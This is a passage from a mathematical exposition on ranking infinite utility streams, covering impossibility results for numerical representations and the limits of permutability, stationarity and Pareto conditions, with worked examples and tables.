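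How much we lose without a scale is debatable. Crespo and colleagues (2007), in the working-paper version of their article, suggest that a scoring function measures how much better one stream is than another. This claim is too strong, because if W represents a ranking, so does W³, which orders the streams the same way but with different gaps between scores. Dutta thinks that an ordering of all streams is enough for many purposes. An ordering settles any choice between two policies, but people can use it only if they know what it is.

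### Rankings with gaps

Basu and Mitra's theorem adds something even for an incomplete ranking such as the Suppes-Sen principle. An incomplete preorder cannot have a numerical representation in the full sense, but the theorem also rules out a weaker kind of function. The proof assumes only that the function gives a strictly better stream a higher number and equally good streams the same number. The function may order unranked pairs in any way.

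Economists call such a function a Richter-Peleg representation. With three periods, the sum of the rewards represents the Suppes-Sen principle in this way. The sum agrees with the principle wherever the principle ranks two streams, and it also scores streams that the principle does not rank against each other, such as (3, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), which get 3 and 2. Such a function would be useful for infinite streams as well. If one of the available streams had the highest score, no other available stream could be strictly better, so a planner could find an acceptable choice by maximising the score even though the ranking does not compare every pair.

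*Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (2025) shows that a function satisfies strong monotonicity and finite permutability exactly when it is a Richter-Peleg representation of the Suppes-Sen principle. This is because the principle satisfies both conditions, and every other preorder that satisfies them, including the one such a function induces, contains the principle's rankings.

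Basu and Mitra's theorem is therefore equivalent to saying that the Suppes-Sen principle has no Richter-Peleg representation. It follows that no preorder that satisfies strong monotonicity and finite permutability has one, however many pairs it ranks.

The same work traces the failure to a classical obstacle in the theory of the economist Gérard Debreu. A ranking that can be represented by numbers must be *separable*, which roughly means that some countable set of alternatives includes one between the two sides of every strict comparison. The rational numbers do this for the number line. A separable ranking that satisfies the Suppes-Sen principle would need a stream between a(z) and b(z) for each z. No stream could work for both z and a larger y, because it would have to be at most as good as b(z) and at least as good as a(y), which is strictly better than b(z). So uncountably many streams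 are needed.

One might try to represent a ranking with several functions, so that u is at least as good as v when every function gives u at least as high a score. Pairs that the functions order differently are left unranked. Banerjee and Dubey (2009), in *On multi-utility representation of equitable intergenerational preferences*, show that the impossibility persists when the number of functions is restricted.

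For a countable list of functions W₁, W₂, W₃, …, the impossibility follows from the original theorem. The list can be combined into one function by taking the arctangent of each score to keep it bounded, multiplying the kth result by 1/2ᵏ, and adding the terms. If u is strictly better than v, no function gives u a lower score and at least one gives it a higher score, so the sum is higher for u. If u and v are equally good, the sums are equal. The sum would therefore be a single function of the kind Basu and Mitra ruled out.

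With enough functions, on the other hand, any preorder can be represented trivially. Each stream s gets a function that assigns 1 to every stream at least as good as s and 0 to all others. But this requires one function for each stream, and each function only records part of the ranking it was supposed to replace.

### Gains in infinitely many periods

Like Lauwers, Crespo and colleagues find strong monotonicity too strict for a society with infinitely many generations. They compare such a society to the economist Robert Aumann's model of a market with a continuum of traders, in which no individual has any weight. They replace strong monotonicity with *Infinite Pareto*, which requires one stream to be ranked strictly above another only when it is higher in infinitely many periods and lower in none. A ranking can therefore satisfy Infinite Pareto without placing (2, 1, 1, 1, …) above (1, 1,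 1, 1, …).

The original proof fails under this condition, because b(z) differs from a(z) in only one period and may have the same score. Crespo and colleagues repair it by changing infinitely many 0s in a(z) to 1s. They choose a decreasing sequence of rational numbers that converges to z, and make the change in the periods that correspond to these numbers. The resulting stream, c(z), has a higher score than a(z) by Infinite Pareto.

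For z = 0.4, the sequence might be 0.9, 0.65, 0.525, 0.4625, and so on, with each term halving the distance to 0.4. Compare c(0.4) with a(0.6). Only 0.9 and 0.65 are at or above 0.6, so c(0.4) is higher than a(0.6) in just two periods. It is lower in infinitely many others, because infinitely many rationals between 0.4 and 0.6 are not in the sequence. Two swaps in c(0.4) therefore produce a stream that is nowhere above a(0.6) and is lower in infinitely many periods. For any y larger than z, only finitely many members of the sequence are at or above y, so finitely many swaps always suffice. The intervals from W(a(z)) to W(c(z)) therefore do not overlap, which leads to the same contradiction as before.

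Thus no function combines Infinite Pareto with finite permutability, even if rewards take only two values. Treating single generations as negligible does not help.

Crespo and colleagues also weaken permutability. They require only that if u is higher than v in infinitely many periods and lower in none, every finite rearrangement of u scores more than every finite rearrangement of v. W may therefore give (3, 1, 0, …) and (1, 3, 0, …) different scores. The impossibility still holds, because the proof uses swaps only to show that one stream is strictly better than another.

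For rankings based on running totals, the proof does not need permutability at all. One stream *overtakes* another if its running total is higher at every date from some point on. Take b(0.3) and a(0.45) again, for which the original proof needed a swap:

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running total of b(0.3) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Running total of a(0.45) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

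From period 7 onwards a(0.45) is ahead. Its lead never shrinks, because b(0.3) is higher only in period 1, and the lead grows without limit, because infinitely many rationals lie between 0.3 and 0.45. So a(0.45) overtakes b(0.3) without any rearrangement. Similarly, b(z) overtakes a(z) for every z, and a(y) overtakes b(z) whenever y > z. A function that scored the overtaking stream higher would produce the same uncountable collection of intervals.

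The published article states the result for functions that satisfy finite permutability and preserve overtaking. In the working paper, Crespo and colleagues prove the stronger theorem that no function preserves overtaking, whether or not it satisfies finite permutability, as long as rewards can take at least two values. An agent who compares policies by overtaking therefore cannot replace the pairwise comparisons with scores.

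### An aversion to inequality instead of permutability

The argument with intervals also applies to rankings that favour equality. In *The impossibility of social evaluations of infinite streams with strict inequality aversion*, Alcantud considers a principle called Altruistic Equity. Suppose a high reward in one period is lowered, a low reward in another is raised by a larger amount, and the first is still at least as high as the second. The principle then requires the new stream to be strictly better. Alcantud combines it with weak monotonicity, under which raising rewards never makes a stream worse. He assumes neither strong monotonicity nor permutability.

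Let the possible rewards be 0, 3, 5 and 6. For each z, one stream begins with 6 and 3 and continues with a 3 for each rational below z and a 0 for every other rational. A second stream begins with 5 and 5 and continues in the same way. The second stream's reward is 1 lower in period 1 and 2 higher in period 2, so it must have a higher score.

Let y be larger than z, and choose a later period whose rational lies between them. In that period, the first stream of y has a 3 and the second stream of z has a 0. Alter the first stream of y by lowering this 3 to 0 and raising period 2 from 3 to 5. By Altruistic Equity, the altered stream is worse than the original, because undoing the change would lower period 2 by only 2 and raise the later period by 3. But the altered stream begins with 6 and 5 and is nowhere below the second stream of z. So the first stream of y has a higher score than the second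 stream of z, and the intervals again do not overlap.

The theorem holds for any reward set with four levels whose gaps widen towards the bottom, as the gaps of 1, 2 and 3 do here. So even an aversion to inequality that is sensitive to the order of rewards can be incompatible with a numerical scale.

### Gains in a share of the periods

Scoring functions become possible if fewer gains have to raise the score. Gains in a certain share of the periods fall between gains in infinitely many periods and gains in all of them. A gain in every tenth period affects a tenth of the future. A gain in periods 1, 4, 9, 16, … affects infinitely many periods, but their share shrinks to zero.

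*Lower asymptotic Pareto* requires one stream to rank strictly above another if its reward is never lower and the share of periods in which it is higher stays above some positive number in the long run. *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (2020) reports that in 2019 Petri gave an explicit function that satisfies this property and finite permutability when rewards can take only finitely many values.

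The lower limit of the running average is one function that works. If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to 10, for instance, each gain is at least 1, so gains in at least a tenth of the periods in the long run raise the lower limit by at least 0.1. Rearranging finitely many rewards changes the running total by a bounded amount. Dividing that amount by ever more periods shrinks it to zero, so the limit stays the same. The gain in periods 1, 4, 9, 16, … also leaves the limit unchanged, so the function does not satisfy Infinite Pareto and does not contradict the theorem about it.

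### Gains in one period or in all of them

Another option is to require the function to rank a stream higher when its reward rises in a single period or in every period, but to require nothing in between. Whether such a function exists depends on the possible rewards.

Such a function, W, exists if rewards are the whole numbers 0, 1, 2, and so on. Two streams belong to the same group if they agree from some date on, and one stream from each group is chosen as its reference. Let S be the sum, over all dates, of a stream's reward minus its reference stream's reward, which is finite because only finitely many of these differences are nonzero. W is then the smallest reward in the stream plus (1 + S/(1 + |S|))/2, a term that always lies strictly between 0 and 1.

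For example, if (0, 0, 0, …) is the reference stream of its group, it scores 0.5. In the same group, (1, 0, 0, …) scores 0.75 and (2, 0, 0, …) about 0.83. The stream (1, 1, 1, …) scores between 1 and 2, whatever its reference stream is.

Raising one reward raises S and never lowers the minimum, so the score goes up. Raising every reward raises the minimum by at least 1, which outweighs any change in the other term. Rearranging finitely many rewards keeps the stream in the same group and changes neither the minimum nor S.

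This function can rank other pairs badly. If the reference stream for the group of (1, 0, 1, 0, …) is (5, 0, 1, 0, …), then S is −4 and (1, 0, 1, 0, …) scores 0.1. That ranks it below (0, 0, 0, …), which scores 0.5, although it is higher in every odd period. The construction also assumes that one can choose a reference stream from each of uncountably many groups, and it gives no rule for the choice.

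If rewards can be any number in [0, 1], Basu and Mitra's second theorem already rules out a function that counts both kinds of gain. The impossibility remains even if gains in single periods need not count. *Weak Pareto* requires a stream to be strictly better only if every reward is higher, and *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (2020) summarises Basu and Mitra's 2007 results on it. When rewards are whole numbers, the smallest reward is a function that satisfies weak Pareto and finite permutability, but no such function exists when the reward set contains all of [0, 1]. The smallest reward fails there because a stream may not have one. For example, the rewards in (1/2, 1/3, 1/4, …) are all above 0 but come arbitrarily close to it, so the stream's greatest lower bound is 0, the same as for (0, 0, 0, …).

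### Which reward sets allow a function

In 2011 Ram Sewak Dubey and Tapan Mitra determined exactly which reward sets admit a function that satisfies weak Pareto and finite permutability. According to Alcantud's statement of the result, these are the sets that contain no subset ordered like the integers …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …. Such a subset has no lowest or highest member, and only finitely many members lie between any two. The interval [0, 1] contains one: …, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, ….

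Whether a ranking function exists depends on how the rewards are ordered. The set −1, −1/2, −1/3, …, 1/3, 1/2, 1 is also infinite and bounded, but it admits a ranking function. One such function scores a stream by its smallest reward if it contains a negative reward, and by its largest reward otherwise. These always exist, because any collection of negative rewards from this set has a lowest member and any collection of positive ones has a highest. If every reward rises, the score rises too. If the stream still has a negative reward, its minimum has risen. If it has lost its last negative reward, its score has gone from negative to positive. If it had none to begin with, its maximum has risen.

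The same function works for every set of rewards that contains no copy of the integers. A reward belongs to the upper part of the set if the set contains an infinite descending sequence starting from it, and to the lower part otherwise. No infinite ascending sequence can also start from a reward in the upper part, because the two sequences together would form a copy of the integers. So every nonempty subset of the lower part has a smallest member, and every nonempty subset of the upper part has a largest, as in the example.

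If the reward set contains a copy of the integers, the interval argument rules out a ranking function. We need only consider streams of integers. For each z, give the periods whose rationals are below z the rewards 0, 1, 2, … in order, and give the other periods −1, −2, −3, … in order. Call this stream p(z), and let q(z) be p(z) with every reward raised by 1. By weak Pareto, q(z) has a higher score than p(z).

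For 0.4 and 0.6, the first ten periods, which belong to 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, 1/5, 2/5, 3/5, 4/5 and 1/6, look like this:

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p(0.4) | −1 | 0 | −2 | 1 | −3 | 2 | −4 | −5 | −6 | 3 |
| q(0.4) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 | 3 | −3 | −4 | −5 | 4 |
| q(0.4) rearranged | −1 | 0 | −2 | 1 | −3 | 2 | 3 | −4 | −5 | 4 |
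| p(0.6) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 | 3 | 4 | −3 | −4 | 5 |

The first seven rewards of q(0.4) are the integers from −3 to 3, and those of p(0.6) are the integers from −2 to 4. One can therefore rearrange the first seven rewards of q(0.4) so that each is 1 less than the reward of p(0.6) in the same period. After period 7, p(0.6) is already higher in every period. So p(0.6) has a higher score than q(0.4).

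For any z and any larger y, the same method works once two rationals between z and y have appeared in the list. Each turns one negative reward into a non-negative one, which shifts the range of integers used so far up by 1. The first shift makes up for the extra 1 in q(z), and the second puts p(y) ahead of q(z). The intervals from W(p(z)) to W(q(z)) therefore do not overlap, and there are uncountably many of them. For a reward set such as …, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, …, replacing each integer with the corresponding reward leaves every comparison the same.

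The function built from the smallest and largest rewards violates stationarity. If rewards are whole numbers, it ranks (2, 2, 2, …) above (1, 1, 1, …) but gives (0, 2, 2, 2, …) and (0, 1, 1, 1, …) the same score, because the smallest reward in both is 0.

This second pair suggests a stronger condition, *almost weak Pareto*, which also covers gains in all but finitely many periods. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, find that it is compatible with finite permutability for exactly the same reward sets as weak Pareto. The function they construct for these sets satisfies stationarity and gives every rearrangement of a stream the same value, including rearrangements that move infinitely many rewards.

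## Permutations that move infinitely many rewards

Full permutability contradicts strong monotonicity, so Dubey and Laguzzi's function can give all rearrangements of a stream the same value only because some gains do not raise that value. The contradiction does not involve a numerical scale, so it applies to every preorder, however few pairs it ranks.

Let u = (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …), and let v = (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) be the same stream with the 0 in period 2 replaced by a 1. By strong monotonicity, v is strictly better. But v is also a permutation of u. The 1s in periods 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, … move to periods 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, …, and the 0s in periods 2, 4, 6, … move to periods 4, 6, 8, …, so every period still has exactly one reward. By full permutability, u and v are therefore equally good.

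This could not happen with finitely many periods, because the extra 1 would change the number of 1s. Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, credit the contradiction to Luc Van Liedekerke, who published it in 1995.

### Gains in every period

Weakening monotonicity to weak Pareto does not always help, because an infinite rearrangement can raise every reward. Lauwers (2010), in *Intergenerational equity, efficiency, and constructibility*, gives an example:

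| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 3/2 | 1/3 | 7/4 | 1/5 | 11/6 | 1/7 | 15/8 |
| After | 3/2 | 7/4 | 1 | 11/6 | 1/3 | 15/8 | 1/5 | 19/10 |

Period 1 receives the reward of period 2, each even period receives the reward of the next even period, and each odd period after period 1 receives the reward of the previous odd period. The rearranged stream is strictly better than the original by weak Pareto, but equally good by full permutability.

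The rewards in this example, …, 1/5, 1/3, 1, 3/2, 7/4, …, are ordered like the integers. The same construction works for any reward set that contains a subset ordered this way. For all other reward sets, the function built from smallest and largest rewards satisfies both conditions, since it depends only on which rewards occur, not when. Dubey and Mitra's dividing line for scoring functions with finite permutability therefore also holds for preorders with full permutability.

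In *Intertemporal equity and the extension of the Ramsey criterion*, Fleurbaey and Michel (2003) use dilemmas between reasonable axioms to classify rankings of infinite streams, including well-known extensions of Ramsey's criterion. Goodman and Lederman list one of Fleurbaey and Michel's theorems among the results that strengthen Van Liedekerke's.

### Finite and infinite orbits

Some infinite rearrangements are harmless. Suppose an agent is indifferent to exchanging the rewards of periods 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and so on. Applying this rearrangement twice returns every reward to its original period. The periods a reward occupies as the rearrangement is repeated form its orbit, so each orbit here contains two periods.

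A rearrangement whose orbits are all finite cannot conflict with strong monotonicity. It only reorders the rewards within each orbit, so each orbit's total stays the same. If the reward rises in one period, it must fall in another period of the same orbit.

An infinite orbit does produce a conflict. For example, moving rewards along the path … → 5 → 3 → 1 → 2 → 4 → 6 → … turns (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …) into (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, …), because the 1s in periods 2, 4, 6, … move to periods 4, 6, 8, …, and period 2 receives the 0 from period 1. The new stream is strictly worse by strong monotonicity. The same conflict arises for any other infinite orbit if the rewards are 0 up to some point on the path and 1 after it. Lauwers points out that two reward levels are enough.

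Rearrangements that are harmless on their own can combine into a harmful one. Swapping periods 2 and 3, 4 and 5, 6 and 7, and so on in (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …) gives (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …). Then swapping periods 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and so on gives (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, …). Each rearrangement has only finite orbits, but together they move rewards along the infinite path above. By transitivity, an agent with strongly monotone preferences cannot be indifferent to both rearrangements.

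Mitra and Basu (2007), in *On the Existence of Paretian Social Welfare Quasi-Orderings for Infinite Utility Streams*, determined exactly which collections of rearrangements a strongly monotone preorder can treat as irrelevant. Every rearrangement in the collection must have only finite orbits, and the collection must be a group, meaning that carrying out two members in succession, or undoing one, also gives a member. Demichelis, Mitra and Sorger (2010) restate the result in *Intergenerational equity and stationarity*.

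Conversely, for every group of rearrangements with finite orbits, some strongly monotone preorder ranks each stream equally with its rearrangements under the group. One example is the Suppes-Sen principle with the group's rearrangements in place of the finite ones. It is strongly monotone because a rearrangement with finite orbits cannot raise one reward without lowering another.

The group condition excludes the class of *variable-step* permutations, which Fleurbaey and Michel considered. A permutation is variable-step if, for arbitrarily late dates T, it rearranges the first T rewards only among themselves. Swapping 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on does this at every even date, and swapping 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and so on does it at every odd date. An agent with strongly monotonic preferences cannot be indifferent to both, so it cannot be indifferent to all variable-step permutations.

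### How far permutability can go

Most proposals for extending finite permutability use *fixed-step* permutations, which Lauwers introduced for this purpose in 1997. A fixed-step permutation divides the periods into blocks of equal length and rearranges rewards only within the blocks. For example, swapping neighbours uses blocks of length 2. These permutations form a group, because a rearrangement within blocks of 2 followed by one within blocks of 3 stays within blocks of 6. The group also contains every finite rearrangement, because one that moves only the first T rewards stays within blocks of length T.

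Indifference to fixed-step permutations makes (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …) equally good, and makes (0, 2, 0, 2, …) strictly better than (1, 0, 1, 0, …). The Suppes-Sen principle ranks neither pair.

Mitra and Basu asked whether the fixed-step group could be enlarged without producing an infinite orbit. Lauwers proved that it can, and Demichelis and colleagues gave explicit examples. One of their groups contains the permutation that reverses the order of the rewards within periods 2 to 4, 5 to 9, 10 to 16, and so on, where each block ends at a square number. This is not a fixed-step permutation, because the blocks grow without limit. More generally, the group contains every permutation that, for some k, rearranges the first k² rewards among themselves, and likewise the first 4k², the first 9k², and so on. It includes the fixed-step permutations, because blocks of length k also end at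 each of these periods. Using fourth powers instead of squares gives a still larger group.

However, there is no explicit largest extension. Two permissible groups may be incompatible, as with the swaps that start in period 1 and those that start in period 2, so constructing a maximal group, one that cannot be enlarged, requires choosing between them in every such case. Lauwers studied groups that, if they contain a permutation, also contain every other permutation that keeps each reward within its orbit under the first. He showed that a maximal group of this kind involves an ultrafilter, which nobody can construct explicitly and whose existence depends on the axiom of choice.

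Lauwers takes this result as a further argument for fixed-step permutations, since they at least have an explicit description. That is a practical advantage, but it does not show that they capture equal treatment. The fixed-step group contains the swaps of 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on, but not those of 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and so on. An agent who accepts this group ranks (0, 1, 0, 1, …) equal to (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and strictly above (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, …). Under a group that contains the other swaps instead, (0, 1, 0, 1, …) is equal to (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, …) and strictly worse than (1, 0, 1, 0, …). It is hard to see why either ranking would be fairer than the other.

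### The clash with stationarity

If stationarity holds, even swapping neighbouring rewards must sometimes matter. Let u = (2, 0, 2, 0, …). Swapping the two rewards in each successive pair gives (0, 2, 0, 2, …), which is u with a 0 in front, written (0, u). Suppose the swap does not matter, so that u and (0, u) are equally good. By stationarity, they remain equally good when a 0 is put in front of each, so (0, u) is as good as (0, 0, u). By transitivity, u is then as good as (0, 0, u). But u = (2, 0, u), which is strictly better than (0, 0, u) by strong monotonicity.

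Delaying both streams by one period turns the swaps of 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on into swaps of 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and so on. Stationarity therefore commits an agent who accepts the first set of swaps to accepting the second. Strong monotonicity does not allow both, because combining them again produces an infinite orbit.

Demichelis and colleagues credit Dutta with raising the issue in 2007. He showed that strongly monotone and stationary preferences imply time preference in at least some comparisons between infinite rearrangements of the same stream. Mitra showed in unpublished notes from the same year that the overtaking criterion, which is stationary, satisfies no extension of finite permutability.

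Stationarity allows some infinite rearrangements. Suppose the agent is indifferent to swapping periods 4 and 5, 9 and 10, 16 and 17, and so on, at every square number from 4 upwards. Delaying the streams by one period produces swaps of 5 and 6, 10 and 11, 17 and 18, and so on. Together, the two sets of swaps mix rewards only within periods 4 to 6, 9 to 11, 16 to 18, and so on. Each further delay lengthens these blocks by one period, but the gaps between square numbers grow without limit, so after any finite number of delays, blocks far enough along are still separate and all orbits are finite.

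Demichelis and colleagues construct a group of such rearrangements and show that it is compatible with strong monotonicity and stationarity. Blocks can have any length, as long as almost all periods, in the long run, are the last in their block. Infinitely many rewards then stay in place, and the others move by distances that become negligible relative to their dates. The fixed-step group and the groups based on squares or higher powers do not meet the condition on blocks. Demichelis and colleagues suspect that any infinite rearrangement compatible with strong monotonicity and stationarity leaves infinitely many rewards in place, but they did not prove it.

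Someone who wants stationarity can therefore add very little to finite permutability. In particular, they cannot count (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …) as equally good, the judgement that makes infinite rearrangements attractive.

### Full permutability with weaker monotonicity

Full permutability is easy to satisfy if many gains need not raise the score. For example, no rearrangement of a bounded stream changes its infimum, lower limit or upper limit, so each of these can serve as a scoring function. The *infimum* is the greatest number that no reward falls below. The *lower limit* is the smallest value that the rewards keep returning to or approaching, and the *upper limit* is the largest such value. The stream (0, 1, 3, 1, 3, …) has infimum 0, lower limit 1 and upper limit 3.

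The infimum depends only on which rewards occur. The other two depend on how many rewards lie above or below each level, particularly on whether that number is finite. Rearranging the rewards does not change these facts. None of the three functions falls when rewards rise.

But none of them satisfies weak Pareto when rewards can be any number in [0, 1], because all three give (1/2, 1/3, 1/4, …) a score of 0. The lower and upper limits also ignore any change to finitely many periods, however many. The infimum can respond to a change in a single period, but only if it affects the worst reward.

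Full permutability has much worse consequences when combined with translation invariance. The streams (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, …) and (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, …) are rearrangements of each other, so they are equally good. Subtracting the second from both shows that (0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, …) is as good as (0, 0, 0, …). Then (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …) are also as good as (0, 0, 0, …), since they are rearrangements of (0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, …). Adding (0, 1, 0, 1, …) to both (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 0, 0, …) shows that (1, 1, 1, …) is as good as (0, 1, 0, 1, …), and therefore as good as (0, 0, 0, …). A reward of 1 in every period would then be no better than no reward at all, which is why criteria based on running totals or averages cannot allow all rearrangements.

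A fully permutable function may still be useful as a first filter. A planner could find the streams it ranks highest and then use another rule to choose among them. In his 2014 survey, Lauwers connects this idea with a 1978 proposal by Ferejohn and Page, who wanted broader principles of social choice to rule out the gross inequities that discounting can produce. In the forest example, the lower limit is 0.25 for the sustainable plan and 0 for every plan that destroys the forest, so the first step eliminates the destructive plans, which a discounting planner might choose. The second step still has many streams to choose among because fully permutable functions give so many the same score.

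### Should infinite rearrangements matter?

People who favour indifference to infinite rearrangements can appeal to the same idea that supports finite swaps. If the date of a reward is unimportant, it should not matter whether the good periods are the odd or the even ones. Limiting the condition to finitely many moves looks like a technical device to avoid contradictions.

Goodman and Lederman agree that finite permutability does not fully capture impartiality, because it permits rankings that depend on the order of the periods. For example, the overtaking criterion ranks (1, 0, 1, 0, …) above (0, 1, 0, 1, …) because the first stream's running total is higher at every odd date and equal at every even date. They also note that if infinitely many people live at the same time, there is no natural order in which to add up their well-being.

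However, they reject full permutability as the remedy and instead propose *Permutation Invariance*, under which u is at least as good as v exactly when this still holds after the same rearrangement of both streams. One relation with this property ranks u at least as good as v when no reward in u is lower than the reward in v for the same period. This relation is impartial in the recognisable sense that it gives no period special treatment, but it is not indifferent to rearrangements of a single stream, since it ranks (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) above its rearrangement (1, 0, 1, 0, …).

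Permutation Invariance is compatible with strong monotonicity, but the philosopher Amanda Askell showed in 2018 that the two together rule out completeness. Let w = (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and v = (0, 1, 0, 1, …). Swapping neighbours turns each into the other, so neither can be strictly better, since the reverse would then also hold. Now lower the first reward of w to 0 to get w′ = (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, …), which is strictly worse than w. If w and v were equally good, w′ would also be strictly worse than v. But swapping periods 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on exchanges v and w′, so w′ would also have to be strictly better than v, which is impossible. So w and v must be unranked.

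Permutation Invariance therefore conflicts with fixed-step permutability on the example that motivates the latter. Someone who thinks the odd and even streams are equally good cannot accept both Permutation Invariance and strong monotonicity.

Goodman and Lederman then ask how many pairs a relation with these properties can rank. If rewards are 0 or 1, the largest such relation ranks u at least as high as v when v is higher in only finitely many periods and u is higher in at least as many. For streams that each contain finitely many different rewards, they add an axiom called Quasi-Independence, which requires that if u is at least as good as v, this remains true after both are averaged with the same third stream, using the same weights. The largest relation then ranks u at least as high as v if the sum of the differences u₁ − v₁, u₂ − v₂, … is non-negative, and possibly infinite, whatever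 the order of addition.

This result answers the worry that better axioms might rank more pairs, but only for those who accept Quasi-Independence. Together with the other two axioms, Quasi-Independence rules out preferring (1, 1, 0, 0, …) to (3, 0, 0, …) on grounds of equality. Without Quasi-Independence, a larger relation can rank (2, 0, 2, 0, …) above (0, 1, 0, 1, …), which Goodman and Lederman's relation leaves unranked. Even with all three axioms, their relation is not the largest when a stream can contain infinitely many different rewards. A larger one ranks (1, 0, 1, 0, …) above (0, 1, 0, 1/2, 0, 1/3, …) because the gains stay at 1 while the losses shrink to zero.

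It is disputed whether leaving some pairs of streams unranked is an acceptable solution. Mabrouk (2017), in *Comparing incomparable alternatives when certain intergenerational choice axiom are to be satisfied*, proposes an interpretation that limits when a ranking may treat two streams as incomparable. Under this interpretation, even invariance under fixed-step permutations of both streams is incompatible with stationarity.

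Two streams that repeat every thousand periods illustrate the problem with ignoring order most clearly. One has 999 rewards of 1 followed by a 0, and the other has 999 rewards of 0 followed by a 1, so the first gains a lead of 998 every thousand periods. Full permutability still makes them equally good, because both contain infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s. Permutation Invariance and strong monotonicity together leave them unranked, because a rearrangement turns each stream into the other.

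If the entries are the well-being of infinitely many people with no natural order, listing the same people in a different order can put the second stream ahead, so it is reasonable not to rank the two. For a single agent, the periods have an order, and the agent receives 998 more from the first stream in every thousand periods. An agent can value a unit of reward equally at every date and still care how often rewards arrive. The case for infinite rearrangements is therefore much weaker for the reward streams of a Markov decision process than for an unordered population.

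## Complete rankings that no one can write down

Under finite permutability alone, an agent can rank every pair of streams. In 1980, Svensson proved that some complete preorder satisfies both strong monotonicity and finite permutability. Basu and Mitra's theorem implies that this preorder has no numerical scale. Svensson's proof gives no way to find out how the preorder ranks streams, and later work showed that no explicit description is possible.

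### Extending the Suppes-Sen principle

Svensson starts from the Suppes-Sen principle, to which both conditions commit us anyway, and extends it until it ranks every pair.

Adding a single ranking is easy. The principle does not rank u = (3, 0, 0, …) against v = (1, 1, 0, …). Suppose we decide that u is better. By transitivity, every stream at least as good as u must then be better than every stream that is at most as good as v. For example, (4, 0, 0, …) must be better than (1, 0.5, 0, …), which the principle also leaves unranked.

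These additions never contradict an existing ranking. Suppose we now place x above y because x is at least as good as u and v is at least as good as y. This would be a contradiction only if y were already at least as good as x. But then v would already have been at least as good as u, by way of y and x, whereas u and v were unranked. We could just as well have decided that v is better than u, and the same argument would apply.

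Repeating this step would eventually rank every pair if there were finitely many streams, but no ordinary sequence of steps gets through uncountably many unranked pairs. The mathematician Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that a complete extension still exists and that it keeps all the strict rankings of the original. His lemma relies on the *axiom of choice*, which states that for any collection of non-empty sets, some function picks one member from each. The axiom implies that at least one extension of the Suppes-Sen principle cannot be extended further. This extension must be complete, since an unranked pair would allow one more step.

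Svensson's extension satisfies finite permutability because it keeps the principle's ties, and it is strongly monotone because it keeps the strict rankings. The principle leaves all other comparisons open, so some extensions put (3, 0, 0, …) above (1, 1, 0, …) and others put it below. *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set* (Lauwers, 2009) reports that Walter Bossert, Yves Sprumont and Kotaro Suzumura showed in 2006 that some complete rankings satisfy both conditions and also favour transfers from better-off to worse-off generations.

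### Ranking by an ultrafilter

In *Intertemporal equity and the extension of the Ramsey criterion*, Fleurbaey and Michel used a different construction, which is closer to adding up rewards. They compare two streams u and v using the set of horizons T at which the first T rewards of u total at least as much as those of v. If this set is large enough to be decisive, u is at least as good as v.

An *ultrafilter* is a collection of sets of horizons that specifies which sets are decisive. It does not contain the empty set. If it contains two sets, it also contains their intersection, and if it contains a set, it also contains every set of horizons that includes that set. For every set of horizons, it contains exactly one of that set and its complement.

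For instance, the sets of horizons that contain 10 form an ultrafilter, but it is useless here because it would rank streams by the total of their first ten rewards. The construction therefore needs a *free* ultrafilter, one that contains no finite set. Such an ultrafilter contains every set that leaves out only finitely many horizons, such as the set of all horizons from 1,000 onwards.

The resulting ranking is complete. If the set of horizons at which u's partial sum is at least v's is not decisive, then its complement is, and v's partial sum is larger at every horizon in the complement. The ranking is also transitive. If u's partial sum is at least v's on one decisive set, and v's is at least w's on another, then u's is at least w's on their intersection, which is also decisive.

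Strong monotonicity holds because a stream that is higher at some date and never lower has a higher partial sum from some horizon on. The other stream is then level or ahead at only finitely many horizons, and a finite set of horizons is not decisive. Finite permutability holds because swapping two rewards does not change the partial sums after the later of the two dates. The ranking also satisfies translation invariance, since adding the same stream to u and v does not change the difference between their partial sums.

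If we instead count a set as decisive only when it leaves out finitely many horizons, we get a version of the overtaking criterion. Lauwers points out that enlarging the collection of decisive sets makes more pairs comparable. An ultrafilter is a maximal collection of this kind.

### Streams that take turns in the lead

Let u = (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, …) and v = (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …):

| Horizon | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
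|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial sum of u | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Partial sum of v | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

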